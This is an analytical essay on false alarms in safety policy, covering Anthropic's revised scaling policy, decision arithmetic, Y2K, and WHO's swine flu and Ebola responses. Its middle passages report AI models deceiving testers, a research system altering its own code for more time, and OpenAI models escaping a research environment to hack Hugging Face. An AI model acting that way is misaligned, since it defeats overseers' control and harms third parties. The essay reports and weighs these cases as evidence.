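Version 3 does not show a company weakening its rules after being punished for a false alarm. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, three months before Anthropic first switched on ASL-3, so anger about those safeguards cannot have started it. He blames design flaws. The policy gives another reason, that a company that paused alone would let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

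He thought a pause would look like crying wolf and disproportionate safeguards would turn people against safety policies, so he preferred to change the commitment before either happened. Expected backlash can therefore weaken a commitment even when no alarm has sounded. A study that looked only at what institutions do after false alarms would miss this effect.

Critics have the simpler explanation that the promise was about to become expensive. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, who could recall only one company leader keeping a promise to do something safe and expensive later. The timing is consistent with either explanation, since unachievable safeguards also become a more urgent problem as the threshold approaches. Karnofsky answers that breaking the promise at the last moment would have taught other companies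 that they could drop such policies as soon as the policies became inconvenient.

### Habryka's objections

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, partly agrees. Mowshowitz quotes him calling the old policy "obviously unworkable", and he does not think Anthropic should have paused merely because it had said it would. He objects that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. He recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound them to the mast, as Ulysses was bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. He thinks the company benefited from this impression, which helped its staff justify working there.

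Karnofsky replies that his own writing had always presented these policies as a route to regulation and had discussed escape clauses. Habryka accepts that he was consistent. Karnofsky also disputes that Anthropic could revise the policy at will, because this revision took a year of hard work. He wants revisions to take some effort, but thinks people should judge a change by whether it improves the policy, without a strong presumption against loosening it.

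Habryka is more convincing about what the old promise was worth, since the company abandoned it before it ever led to a pause. But a promise that is slow and embarrassing to break still has some force. Mowshowitz points out that the embarrassment was what enforced the promise, while Karnofsky treats it as a reason to promise less.

A company that uses triggers sparingly to keep its credibility with politicians may lose credibility with the people who relied on its commitments, a risk that arguments for restraint tend to leave out. In this episode, those people included Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had warned about crying wolf in 2023. According to Mowshowitz, Ó hÉigeartaigh asked Anthropic when its firm commitments had come to depend on a favourable environment, and argued that staff had used them to dismiss critics and recruit people worried about safety. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded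 that the company and many of its staff had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they proved to be, and that this deserved criticism.

Habryka's other objection is that politicians were more willing to regulate AI directly than to adopt rules that wait for a model to cross a capability threshold, so direct regulation might have passed instead. His examples include making developers liable for harm, as California's bill SB 1047 would have done, and the moratorium on new data centres that Senator Bernie Sanders has called for. He thinks people worried about AI put too much effort into company policies and the tests to support them, and should have put it into such measures and into explaining the danger to policymakers.

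Karnofsky answers that he has seen little traction for any attempt to slow AI down, whereas testing models for dangerous abilities and adding matching safeguards has changed what companies do and shaped laws in California and the EU. He considers Habryka's comparison unfair because it sets one kind of policy against a range of measures. Habryka had said that most safety work at Anthropic in 2024 and 2025 was organised around the RSP, but he lowered his estimate to 15 or 20 percent after Karnofsky disputed this.

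Neither approach has achieved what its supporters hoped for. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Karnofsky admits that lawmakers have not come close to requiring a pause at a threshold, and what they took from the company frameworks was mostly the duty to have one and report on it. His side can therefore claim more influence on the law, but not on whether it requires a pause, which is the part of an if-then commitment that backlash threatens.

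Another objection is that Karnofsky treats political will as a fact about the world when his own company helps create it. Mowshowitz quotes a LessWrong commenter, I.M.J. McInnis, who wanted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tell the public that a pause was possible and desirable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he argues for slowing down and proposes legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. If his campaign succeeds, Anthropic will have helped change the political climate on which Karnofsky based his case for restraint.

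### How the new approach has worked so far

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to version 3 but came to see it more favourably. They think the best of Anthropic's three options was to drop its promise to pause and explain why. If it had kept the promise, it could have paused and fallen behind, or used the escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they see the loss of the promise as smaller than other critics do.

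They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that the company believed in the danger, whereas a Risk Report that finds the risk too high but justifies deployment anyway will not cause the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra transparency. They think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals, without giving up much.

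Their final verdict depends on what Anthropic does with the policy, and there is now some evidence. One Roadmap goal from February 2026 was to build an internal method that could find ways past the company's weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. This supports Karnofsky's belief that achievable goals get done, although Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself. The company was also moderately confident of success from the start, so this doesn't show whether the Roadmap would make it do something it badly wanted to avoid.

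Karnofsky also predicted that honest assessment would be easier once a positive finding no longer implied a pause. The threshold for automated AI research has since provided a partial test. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models.

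Under the old policy, a finding like this could have required a pause or slowdown, so Anthropic's willingness to announce it fits the prediction. But the company announced it in a prospectus for investors, where a misleading statement can bring lawsuits, and METR had just published its doubts. Either the legal risk or METR's doubts could have encouraged candour regardless of the RSP. The announcement is therefore weak evidence that milder consequences help. METR's review is better evidence that an outside assessor may be more willing than the company to say that a threshold has been crossed.

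Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period at real cost. That test has only just begun, with Anthropic halting general releases of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Chris Painter of METR raises a worry that is harder for the cautious view to answer. As Mowshowitz reports it, without thresholds that force a halt, danger could rise slowly with no single moment that sets off an alarm. If the evidence stays ambiguous for a long time and grows only a little stronger with each model, a company that waits until it can persuade others can find a reason to keep waiting at every step, and the harm itself may be the first evidence that convinces everyone.

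## The case for triggering early and accepting false alarms

A company can guard against the endless waiting that Painter fears by deciding in advance what chance of disaster justifies acting. People who favour early triggers think a very small chance is enough, and they accept the many false alarms that follow.

### How small a chance is enough

Suppose a response costs C and fully prevents a disaster that would cost L. If the disaster has probability p, doing nothing costs p × L on average, while acting costs C whether or not the disaster was coming. Acting is therefore cheaper on average whenever p is greater than C/L.

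*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this rule to Aesop's fable, in which the villagers stop coming after two or three false alarms. If six villagers leave work for an hour at $10 each, the village loses $60. A wolf that kills three sheep worth $200 each costs it $600. The ratio of cost to loss (C/L) is then 0.1, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent, even though up to nine in ten of his alarms could be false.

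With a response cost of 1 and a disaster loss of 100, the threshold falls to 1 percent. If every alarm came at exactly that probability, 99 in 100 would be false, and the loss avoided by preventing one disaster would equal the cost of responding to all 100. Some alarms will have stronger evidence, so the share of false ones should be lower. Fukuda's defence of WHO, that too much vaccine was better than too little, follows the same reasoning.

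People now accuse others of crying wolf for honest warnings about things that turn out fine, even though Aesop's boy was lying. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* describes villagers who find no wolf and call the boy an alarmist, although he had told them that a wolf was unlikely. This attitude discourages people from warning about a modest chance of a terrible outcome. AI safety researchers who are asked whether they cried wolf over an earlier model may be tempted to insist that nobody did, but this concedes that even one unfulfilled warning would be shameful. People who believe that will not give their first warning until the danger is undeniable.

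Alarmists shouldn't be able to excuse every failed warning by saying they only called it possible. A fairer check is to record the probabilities they give and score them over many warnings, but this takes a long time. Someone who correctly gives a 5 percent chance on 20 separate occasions will see nothing happen on any of them about 36 percent of the time. An unbroken run of 100 such false alarms would be strong evidence of exaggeration, but AI companies have fired far too few triggers for a test like that.

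### What the rule takes for granted

The rule assumes that the response prevents all the harm. The threshold is higher when the response prevents less. With the same cost of 1 and loss of 100, a response that prevents half the harm is worthwhile above 2 percent, but one that prevents a fiftieth is worthwhile only above 50 percent. Karnofsky could therefore accept the arithmetic and still oppose a pause by one company, because he expects it to achieve little.

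The rule also requires figures for C and L. A farmer can estimate the loss from frost using past seasons, but nobody has records of AI catastrophes. If L is large enough, the rule justifies almost any response to almost any suspicion, and few people can reliably tell a chance of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000. The rule is most useful when C is small, because then even a rough estimate of the danger may be enough to decide whether to respond.

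*The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) explains why the body's defences trigger early and accept false alarms. Pain, vomiting and anxiety often occur when nothing is wrong, because an unnecessary response usually does little harm and a missing one can be fatal. False alarms from Anthropic's filters against weapons advice do some harm, but less than an unnecessary pause in AI development would. The case for acting early is therefore much easier to make for filters than for a pause.

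Finally, the simple version of the rule treats alarms as independent. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) assumes that the danger is equally likely each time and that one event does not affect the next. Neither assumption fits AI very well, because companies build models on earlier ones and test them in similar ways. A test that overstates one model's abilities will probably overstate the next one's too, so several false alarms may occur in a row.

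Stephenson also shows that a forecaster may want to limit unusually large losses as well as the average loss. In his example, a hazard occurs on about one day in 30, and prevention costs one-tenth as much as the loss. To minimise the average loss, the forecaster should accept false warnings on about 8 percent of the days when nothing happens. To protect against an unusually bad month, the forecaster should accept them on 23 percent of those days. Someone who mainly wants to avoid catastrophe should therefore tolerate more false alarms than someone who wants to minimise the average loss.

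But when a danger is very rare, acting on warnings is worthwhile only if the test is good. Suppose only one model in 1,000 is dangerous and C/L is 1 percent. By Stephenson's formula, acting on a test's warnings beats doing nothing only if the test is about ten times as likely to fire for a dangerous model as for a safe one. With a weaker test, the total burden of responding to false alarms outweighs the harm prevented, even though each response is a small burden. Those who want early triggers for AI generally think the danger is much more common than this, so part of their dispute with sceptics is about the base rate rather than how to treat false alarms.

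### Why success can look like a mistake

A response that prevents a disaster also removes the evidence that the response was needed. Many people call this the prevention paradox. Some writers prefer "preparedness paradox" because the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used "prevention paradox" for the fact that most cases of a disease can occur among people at low or moderate risk.

This effect makes false alarms hard to count. The European Environment Agency looked for cases where regulators took precautions that later proved unnecessary. According to Irish Environment, the agency examined 88 alleged false alarms and judged only four to be false alarms: the US response to swine flu in 1976, and the scares over saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. In about a third of the cases, the evidence pointed to a real risk.

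A critic on Cambridge Network's website objected that the agency's definition almost guaranteed a low number. A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had taken preventive action and the authors had high confidence that the risk was low, which excluded every unresolved dispute. This is a good objection. The study shows that people often call an alarm false before anyone knows whether it is, but not that false alarms are rare.

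### The Year 2000 bug

For decades programmers saved storage space by writing years with two digits, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900. By the late 1990s many people feared that banks, power grids and airlines would fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. The United States spent about $100 billion to prevent this, and estimates of worldwide spending range from $300 billion to $500 billion. Few problems followed. Some Medicare payments were late, a few credit card companies billed customers twice, and a US spy satellite system worked poorly for a few hours.

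The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem concluded in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the threat had been real and the spending necessary. The Australian economist John Quiggin, who had doubted the danger beforehand, thought that most of the money had been wasted. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he pointed to places that had done much less. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. Many small firms and schools had not prepared, and they had few problems when they reopened in January. Quiggin would have repaired the systems that had to keep running and fixed the others only if they failed.

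Italy is a weaker comparison than its reported spending suggests. Goodwin (2000), in *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*, reported that the £1.6 million critics cited as government spending covered only the running costs of the co-ordination office and left out billions spent by government departments and businesses. Russia did spend far less than Britain, but organisations there switched to manual procedures or set their computers' clocks back, which postponed the problem. The Senate committee added that countries that started late could use tools and experience from those that had started early.

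Quiggin answered that if Italy could save money by waiting for American solutions, Australia could have done the same. He also noted that if the usual account of the bug was right, the countries with the oldest computer systems should have suffered most. These are fair criticisms of what Australia spent, but they don't show that the early work was needless, since somebody had to develop the solutions before others could borrow them.

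Small firms are a better comparison because they operated in the same countries as the organisations that had prepared. They still depended on banks, telephone networks and electricity companies that had made repairs, so those repairs may have partly protected them. In surveys before the new year, more than 70 percent of companies said the bug had already caused them failures, almost none of which the public had noticed. The bug was therefore real, but often easy to fix after a failure, as Quiggin maintained.

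The most alarming forecasts concerned chips that were built into machinery and that engineers could not simply reprogram. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 percent of these chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested a failure rate of 0.001 percent, at least 2,000 times lower. This part of the alarm was largely false, but the better evidence came too late to save much of the money.

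For large, old computer systems, the alarm was probably correct. Bob Hammersley, a senior IT manager at the supermarket chain Sainsbury's, told Goodwin that its tills would have stopped if the company had ignored the problem. In Slate's *Was Y2K a waste*, Leon Kappelman, an information systems professor, estimated that 80 to 90 percent of the spending was worthwhile. Both men had worked on the preparations and had reason to defend them. Kappelman's percentage is only a guess, but Hammersley's claim is specific and plausible.

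Nobody can replace it with a much better one, because governments did not investigate properly afterwards. Australia's final report was 17 pages long and contained no cost-benefit analysis. Companies and countries had no reason to publicize their failures, and 32 countries officially reported no incidents, although news services had described problems in many of them. People would have learned far more from an early comparison of similar systems with and without repairs than from the argument over Italy.

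The paradox also protected wasteful Y2K spending from criticism. Quiggin observed that managers who urged a complete overhaul ran little risk, since they could credit a quiet New Year to their own work. Managers who advised against it would have faced blame, and perhaps lawsuits, if anything had failed. In January 2000, some American businesses threatened to sue their suppliers for exaggerating the danger, but five years later Quiggin could find no litigation over excessive spending. Officials may therefore face little punishment for an apparent false alarm, even a very expensive one, and can have stronger reasons to overreact than to hold back.

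### Waiting for evidence that nobody can dispute

Governments could avoid nearly all false alarms by waiting for proof of harm, but they might then act too late. For example, a rule could take effect only after somebody had used AI to make a biological weapon they could not have made without it. That would be easy to defend, but the first attack with such a weapon might be the catastrophe the rule was supposed to prevent.

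Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think it unlikely that a smaller accident will frighten governments into acting before a large one, though others hope it will. In *The Lemoine Effect*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, they argue that the most easily alarmed person raises each concern about AI too early, and that others rightly dismiss it. By the time the technology has improved enough to justify the concern, people have learned to ignore it. They name the effect after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient.

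Yudkowsky and Soares give examples of warning signs that changed little. Researchers caught models from OpenAI and Anthropic deceiving the people testing them, and a research system from Sakana AI tried to alter its own code to gain more time for a task. None of these systems was very dangerous, so each incident was easy to dismiss. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to cross a "dull reddish-brown line" long before a bright red one, and to grow used to it as the colour slowly changes.

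This is a plausible account of how people get used to danger, but Yudkowsky and Soares support it with anecdotes rather than measurements of concern before and after each incident. OpenAI's decision to slow work on Astra shows that a company can still respond to a test result without waiting for a disaster. The argument is also awkward for anyone who wants more alarms, because if people learn from premature warnings to ignore later ones, a trigger that fires too early could add to the problem.

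One proposal for resisting this gradual change is a retroactive if-then commitment. Developers would ask what rule a cautious person would have written several years ago and act as if they had adopted it. Someone writing in 2020 might have called for a pause once AI systems appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their developers' aims. Models have since done both in experiments. Supporters conclude that companies should now pause until safety researchers agree on the right protections and the companies put them in place.

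The exercise is useful because it shows when people have moved a threshold without admitting it. But nobody made the imagined promise, and anyone making it then would have known much less about AI than people do today. Some behaviour that sounded terrifying in 2020 has turned out to be possible in systems too weak to do much harm. Developers who no longer fear a particular result may have learned something, but if they can't explain why they changed their minds, they have probably just become used to it. A retroactive commitment is therefore a better reason to reopen a decision than to pause automatically.

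Even if the threshold is right, the arithmetic has a serious gap because it counts the harm of each false alarm as C and treats the next decision as independent. If people respond to a needless pause by ignoring a later warning, part of the harm from that miss should be counted as harm from the pause. In one version of Roulston and Smith's model, where people comply less as false alarms become more common, the best threshold rises from 1 percent to about 30 percent.

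## The case that backlash is a deserved correction

Roulston and Smith's model assumes that people comply less simply because earlier alarms were false. Those who see backlash as a correction think compliance depends more on how the people who raised the alarm behave afterwards. In their view, the public will forgive an honest mistake, and institutions lose trust mainly by hiding conflicts of interest and refusing to admit error.

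### How WHO lost credibility

Peter Sandman, an American risk communication consultant, and his colleague Jody Lanard made this case about swine flu in June 2010. Both had worked for WHO and admitted that their clients had influenced what they wrote. They thought WHO was right to raise the alarm and that the charge of a fake pandemic was false, but they blamed WHO for making the charge believable.

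They argued that WHO's worst error was refusing to say that the pandemic had turned out mild. In May 2009 WHO had called the disease outside Mexico mild, but by June its officials preferred "moderate", and they kept to that word for the next year. Yet WHO had long called the 1968 pandemic mild, and its planning forecast of millions of deaths assumed a mild pandemic. In April 2010 WHO's director for South-East Asia was asked whether the organisation had exaggerated the scare. He said that it had, but within hours WHO issued a retraction in his name.

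Sandman and Lanard suspected that officials avoided the word "mild" because they feared people would drop their guard. But people could see that the disease was mostly mild, and had little reason to heed warnings about the future from officials who seemed not to have noticed. Some then blamed the advisers' ties to drug companies. Such ties had been routine for decades, and Sandman and Lanard thought they became a scandal only after people had stopped believing WHO about the disease.

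They drafted a statement for WHO in which it would deny inflating the threat to enrich drug companies, but admit that it had never properly acknowledged how mild the pandemic was or scaled back its early warnings. WHO could still warn that a later wave might be worse. Like Stöhr, they thought WHO should have changed its message in mid-2009. They also wanted WHO to admit that its new guidelines had dropped five references to severity, and to accept much sooner that it published too little about its advisers' interests.

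The pandemic looks less mild when measured in years of life lost. In a 2010 study, Cécile Viboud and colleagues estimated that Americans lost 1.97 million years of life to it, more than the 1.69 million lost in the 1968 pandemic. Sandman and Lanard accepted this measure as valid, but noted that influenza experts had started using it only once the death toll looked low. Their evidence about trust is thin, because they relied on news coverage, professional experience and letters from acquaintances inside WHO, and had no survey showing who had lost confidence or why.

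WHO's conduct supports them better. In December 2009 it answered concerns about its advisers by describing its existing safeguards. On 10 June 2010, a week after Flynn's report and the *BMJ* investigation appeared, it conceded that it had published advisers' interests inconsistently and promised to publish them routinely. Although much of the harsher criticism was unfair, it drew a concession that milder complaints had not.

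### Fear as a sales pitch

Critics of the AI industry make a similar argument about organisations with more to gain than WHO, which had no vaccine to sell. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the models they describe as dangerous, run many of the tests themselves and choose which results to publish.

Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch". She says that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned of existential risk in 2023 and that he and his peers now prefer to warn about lost jobs. Altman has also accused his competitor Anthropic of fear-based marketing, after it restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most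 successful strategy*, argues that AI companies flood the public with warnings about future risks, whereas cigarette makers in the 1950s responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research.

Outsiders can rarely check these claims about motive. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) gives a more concrete example. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a document on the model's training and failures, describes how the model got a human worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, but it leaves out the prompts and interventions of the people running the test. System cards resemble the warnings that drug companies must give, but AI companies publish them voluntarily and decide what to include.

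Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, found similar gaps in the evidence on Mythos. In remarks the institute published, she noted that Anthropic had not compared the model with existing automated security tools or said how often it reported flaws that weren't there.

Gavin Baker, an investor who criticized Amodei's warnings, complained that Amodei was turning the public against AI and making business difficult for the whole industry (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Amodei replied in August 2026, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. He called the public's dislike of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" with causes going back decades, and said the most accurate criticism was that AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

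Baker's complaint is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear sells. They could both be true if warnings impress investors and corporate customers while alarming everyone else, but these critics give no measurements of either effect. A company can also profit from an accurate warning. Kahn reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, and that OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks.

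### Safety rules as a weapon against rivals

In an October 2025 post, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He meant that Anthropic wanted rules that it could easily follow and smaller competitors could not. He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, who had written that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

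The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that Clark called the attack "perplexing". A week later, Amodei (2025) replied more fully in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei also argued that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

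The exemption is a good answer to the charge about startups, but a weaker one to Andrew Ng's argument in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026). Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he thinks they are wrong. He objects when big AI companies call the technology dangerous in order to block open-source projects that compete with their products. He compares them to oil companies that, he says, held back nuclear power by spreading fear of it, which led to millions of early deaths from air pollution.

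Ng names no company or rule, so his accusation is hard to test. But the conflict he describes exists whatever anyone's motives are. An if-then commitment that requires a developer to keep a model's weights secure also forbids it to publish them, and a revenue exemption doesn't help a large company that wants to give its models away. Amodei says he favours rules that allow for open models while addressing their particular risks, but it would be hard to do both for a model that could help a novice make a weapon.

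Sacks returned to the subject in August 2026, after leaving his White House role. He warned that an AI regulator would be a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that license drivers, and that models would wait for approval while China pressed ahead. Kahn answered that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison shows that competition can survive regulation, but a three-month inspection might cause an AI company to lose its market, unlike a restaurant.

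### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) is mainly about military AI, but it also criticises frontier safety frameworks for letting companies decide how much danger other people should face. This problem would remain even if every company were honest.

They take their standard from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should estimate the risks and leave society to decide which ones to accept. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. Engineers also set numerical targets for safety equipment. At the strictest of four standard levels, a protective system may fail at most once in 10,000 times it is needed. The builder must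 then produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system meets its target.

Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", by which they mean keeping this tradition's vocabulary while abandoning its substance. A safety case, for instance, is supposed to show that a system meets a target already set, but Google DeepMind's framework uses one to help set the target. Other companies promise that a model will not cause a "catastrophe" but don't define the word or give a number.

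Khlaaf and Myers West are right that companies have been deciding how much risk to accept when the public should decide, but their preferred methods are harder to apply. Engineers can test a valve thousands of times to learn how often it sticks, but nobody has a comparable failure rate for novices trying to build weapons with a chatbot's help. Khlaaf and Myers West also want developers to assess safety for a specific use, which suits a targeting system better than a general model that millions of people use in unforeseen ways. And they treat many of the dangers that companies test for as speculative, which was easier to defend in 2025 than after the Hugging Face attack. A legislature could still make the decision about risk with rough estimates.

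### Does admitting error protect trust?

Experiments partly support the claim that openness protects trust. In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) asked 281 published scientists to imagine that a large study had failed to reproduce a finding. In some versions, the original researcher conceded online that the finding looked wrong, and in others the researcher insisted that it was real. Participants judging another scientist rated the harm to that person's reputation at 2.09 on a five-point scale after an admission and 2.38 after a refusal. Those who imagined themselves as the original researcher expected more harm, an average of 2.87 compared with 2.24 among those judging someone else. Officials who overestimate the harm in the same way may keep quiet when an admission would help them.

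*No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) reports two experiments with 702 people in total. In the first, 337 German speakers read an interview with a fictional psychologist who either doubted one of his old studies or stood by it. Those who read the self-critical version rated his integrity and goodwill 0.2 to 0.4 points higher on a six-point scale, but found his future research no more credible. His plans affected that credibility far more, with readers rating it at about 2.9 if he refused to adopt reforms and about 4.2 if he promised some.

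The second experiment suggested that the gap came mostly from the harm done by denying any fault. This fits Sandman's view that WHO's denials hurt it more than its original warning did. In the first experiment, though, promising many reforms earned the psychologist no more trust than promising a few. An institution might therefore calm its critics with a small promise, and the experiment did not test what happens if it breaks that promise.

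Other kinds of openness seem to earn less trust. *Values in environmental research* describes two experiments about a scientist discussing the health risks of BPA, a chemical used in plastics. Acknowledging personal values either lowered the scientist's credibility or left it unchanged, even among people who shared those values. Publishing its advisers' financial ties in 2009 might likewise have won WHO no extra trust, though it would have spared the agency the later accusation of hiding them.

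Opponents can also use honest corrections against an institution. *From Vaccine Skepticism to Institutional Distrust* describes how American health agencies were vulnerable to blame for revising their guidance as evidence changed, because politicians could present a normal part of science as incompetence or bad faith. The experiments cannot rule out the same problem for AI or pandemics, because they concern individual scientists whose errors did not harm the participants, while a government that has bought millions of unwanted vaccine doses has more to explain.

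### Which criticisms better process could answer

Some complaints about the responses to swine flu and AI are about things institutions could have done differently while still raising the alarm. Other complaints would follow almost any expensive response to a threat that turned out to be mild.

| Criticism | What better process could achieve | What would probably remain |
|---|---|---|
| WHO hid its advisers' names and interests | Publishing both would remove the secrecy | Suspicion of experts with industry ties |
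| WHO would not call the pandemic mild | An early change of message would match what people saw | Complaints that the first warning was too strong |
| Governments wasted money on vaccine | Clear reasons, recorded in advance, would make the bet easier to defend | Anger over the unused doses |
| AI companies publish alarming results selectively | Error rates and full test conditions would let outsiders check them | Disputes over what the results mean |
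| AI companies set their own thresholds | A public body could set them instead | Opposition from people who want no regulator |
| Safety rules hinder competitors | Exemptions could protect small companies | Delays for large developers and limits on open models |

The press can sensationalize even a careful warning. Before WHO declared the pandemic, Fukuda told reporters that perhaps a third of the world's people could catch the virus, and asked them not to report this as a prediction. One headline the next day read "2 Billion Infected? WHO Stokes Swine Flu Fear".

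The critics of AI companies also want incompatible corrections. Sacks and Ng want fewer restrictions on development, and a company that accepted the oversight other critics want would confirm Sacks's fears. Khlaaf argued in a September 2026 *Nature* article, listed by the AI Now Institute, for independent oversight with real penalties, as in aviation and banking. Joe Buccino, a retired US Army colonel writing in RealClearWorld, wants mandatory testing and outside audits. He thinks apocalyptic warnings help companies avoid them by suggesting that only developers understand AI well enough to regulate it.

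Criticism is most useful when it identifies a fault that somebody can fix, such as a missing false-positive rate. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, goes further and argues that people should "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims for now. That is sensible advice about advertising, but a company's own tests may give the first sign that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. If people discount test results however well the company documents them, they will miss some real warnings, and the company will have less reason to publish its evidence next time.

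## Did the swine flu criticism delay later emergency declarations?

People who fear that backlash weakens later responses often cite WHO's delay in declaring Ebola an emergency. In 2009, WHO declared swine flu an emergency two days after laboratories linked the American and Mexican cases. In 2014, it declared Ebola an emergency about 20 weeks after a laboratory identified the virus in Guinea. Critics had accused WHO of exaggerating the swine flu pandemic in the years between, and many people have concluded that this accusation caused the delay.

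The order of events fits, but WHO officials had other reasons to hesitate, and some of them wrote those reasons down at the time.

### From the first cases to the declaration

Ebola spreads through the body fluids of people who are already ill, and some outbreaks have killed up to 90 percent of patients. The West African outbreak probably began in December 2013, when an 18-month-old boy fell ill in southern Guinea. Health officials suspected cholera or Lassa fever, and nearly three months passed before a laboratory in Lyon identified the virus.

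| 2014 | What happened | Reported cases, including suspected ones | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| **24 March** | WHO officials recommend an internal "grade 2" emergency, for events with moderate consequences | 111 | 79 |
| **4–10 June** | Senior staff in Africa propose a PHEIC and headquarters advises against it | About 440 | About 200 |
| **Late July** | A sick passenger takes the virus to Nigeria and Chan decides to call an Emergency Committee | About 1,000 | More than 600 |
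| **8 August** | Chan declares a PHEIC | Almost 1,800 | Nearly 1,000 |

By 7 May, WHO had deployed 113 experts to the region, compared with the two to five it had usually sent to earlier Ebola outbreaks. Then the number of new cases fell. Guinea's health minister told WHO's annual assembly that the outbreak was coming under control, and foreign teams began to leave.

The Ebola outbreak only seemed to slow, because many families were hiding sick relatives from medical teams they distrusted and Guinea was reporting only confirmed cases. In Sierra Leone, an American company tested more than 160 samples and found no Ebola. Kekulé (2015) writes in *Learning from Ebola Virus* that WHO did not check the government's claim that the country was free of Ebola before repeating it. Sierra Leone confirmed its first case on 25 May, and hundreds more followed within weeks.

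On 4 June a WHO scientist in Africa told headquarters in Geneva that senior colleagues in the region had proposed declaring a PHEIC. Chan declared one 65 days later. She told a reporter that the case in Nigeria had prompted her to call the committee "whether countries like it or not".

Until late May, WHO's leaders had some reason to think the outbreak was ending. From early June, their own staff were telling them it was not, but they chose to wait.

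Kekulé thinks the outbreak already met the legal definition of a PHEIC in March, which is plausible because the virus had reached Liberia by the end of that month. Chan did not need anyone's permission to declare one. Heath (2016) explains in *Global Emergency Power in the Age of Ebola* that the Director-General must consult the affected country but may declare an emergency over its objection and without its official reports.

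### How a suspicion became an accepted cause

In January 2015, while the Ebola epidemic was still going on, a New York Times profile of Chan, reprinted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Leader of WHO parries critics* (2015), reported that some of her critics and supporters wondered whether swine flu had made her "gun-shy". She said it had not. A former WHO official told the paper, "We are not forgiven if politicians perceive we might have gotten it wrong." That describes a real incentive, but the official did not say it had affected the decision on Ebola.

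Later that month the political scientist Joshua Busby repeated the idea in *WHO is responsible for the failure on Ebola?* (Duck of Minerva, 2015). He and a co-author had suggested that the damage to WHO's reputation might have made it reluctant to declare another emergency too soon. Busby called this "somewhat speculative" and supported it by quoting the New York Times passage about people wondering.

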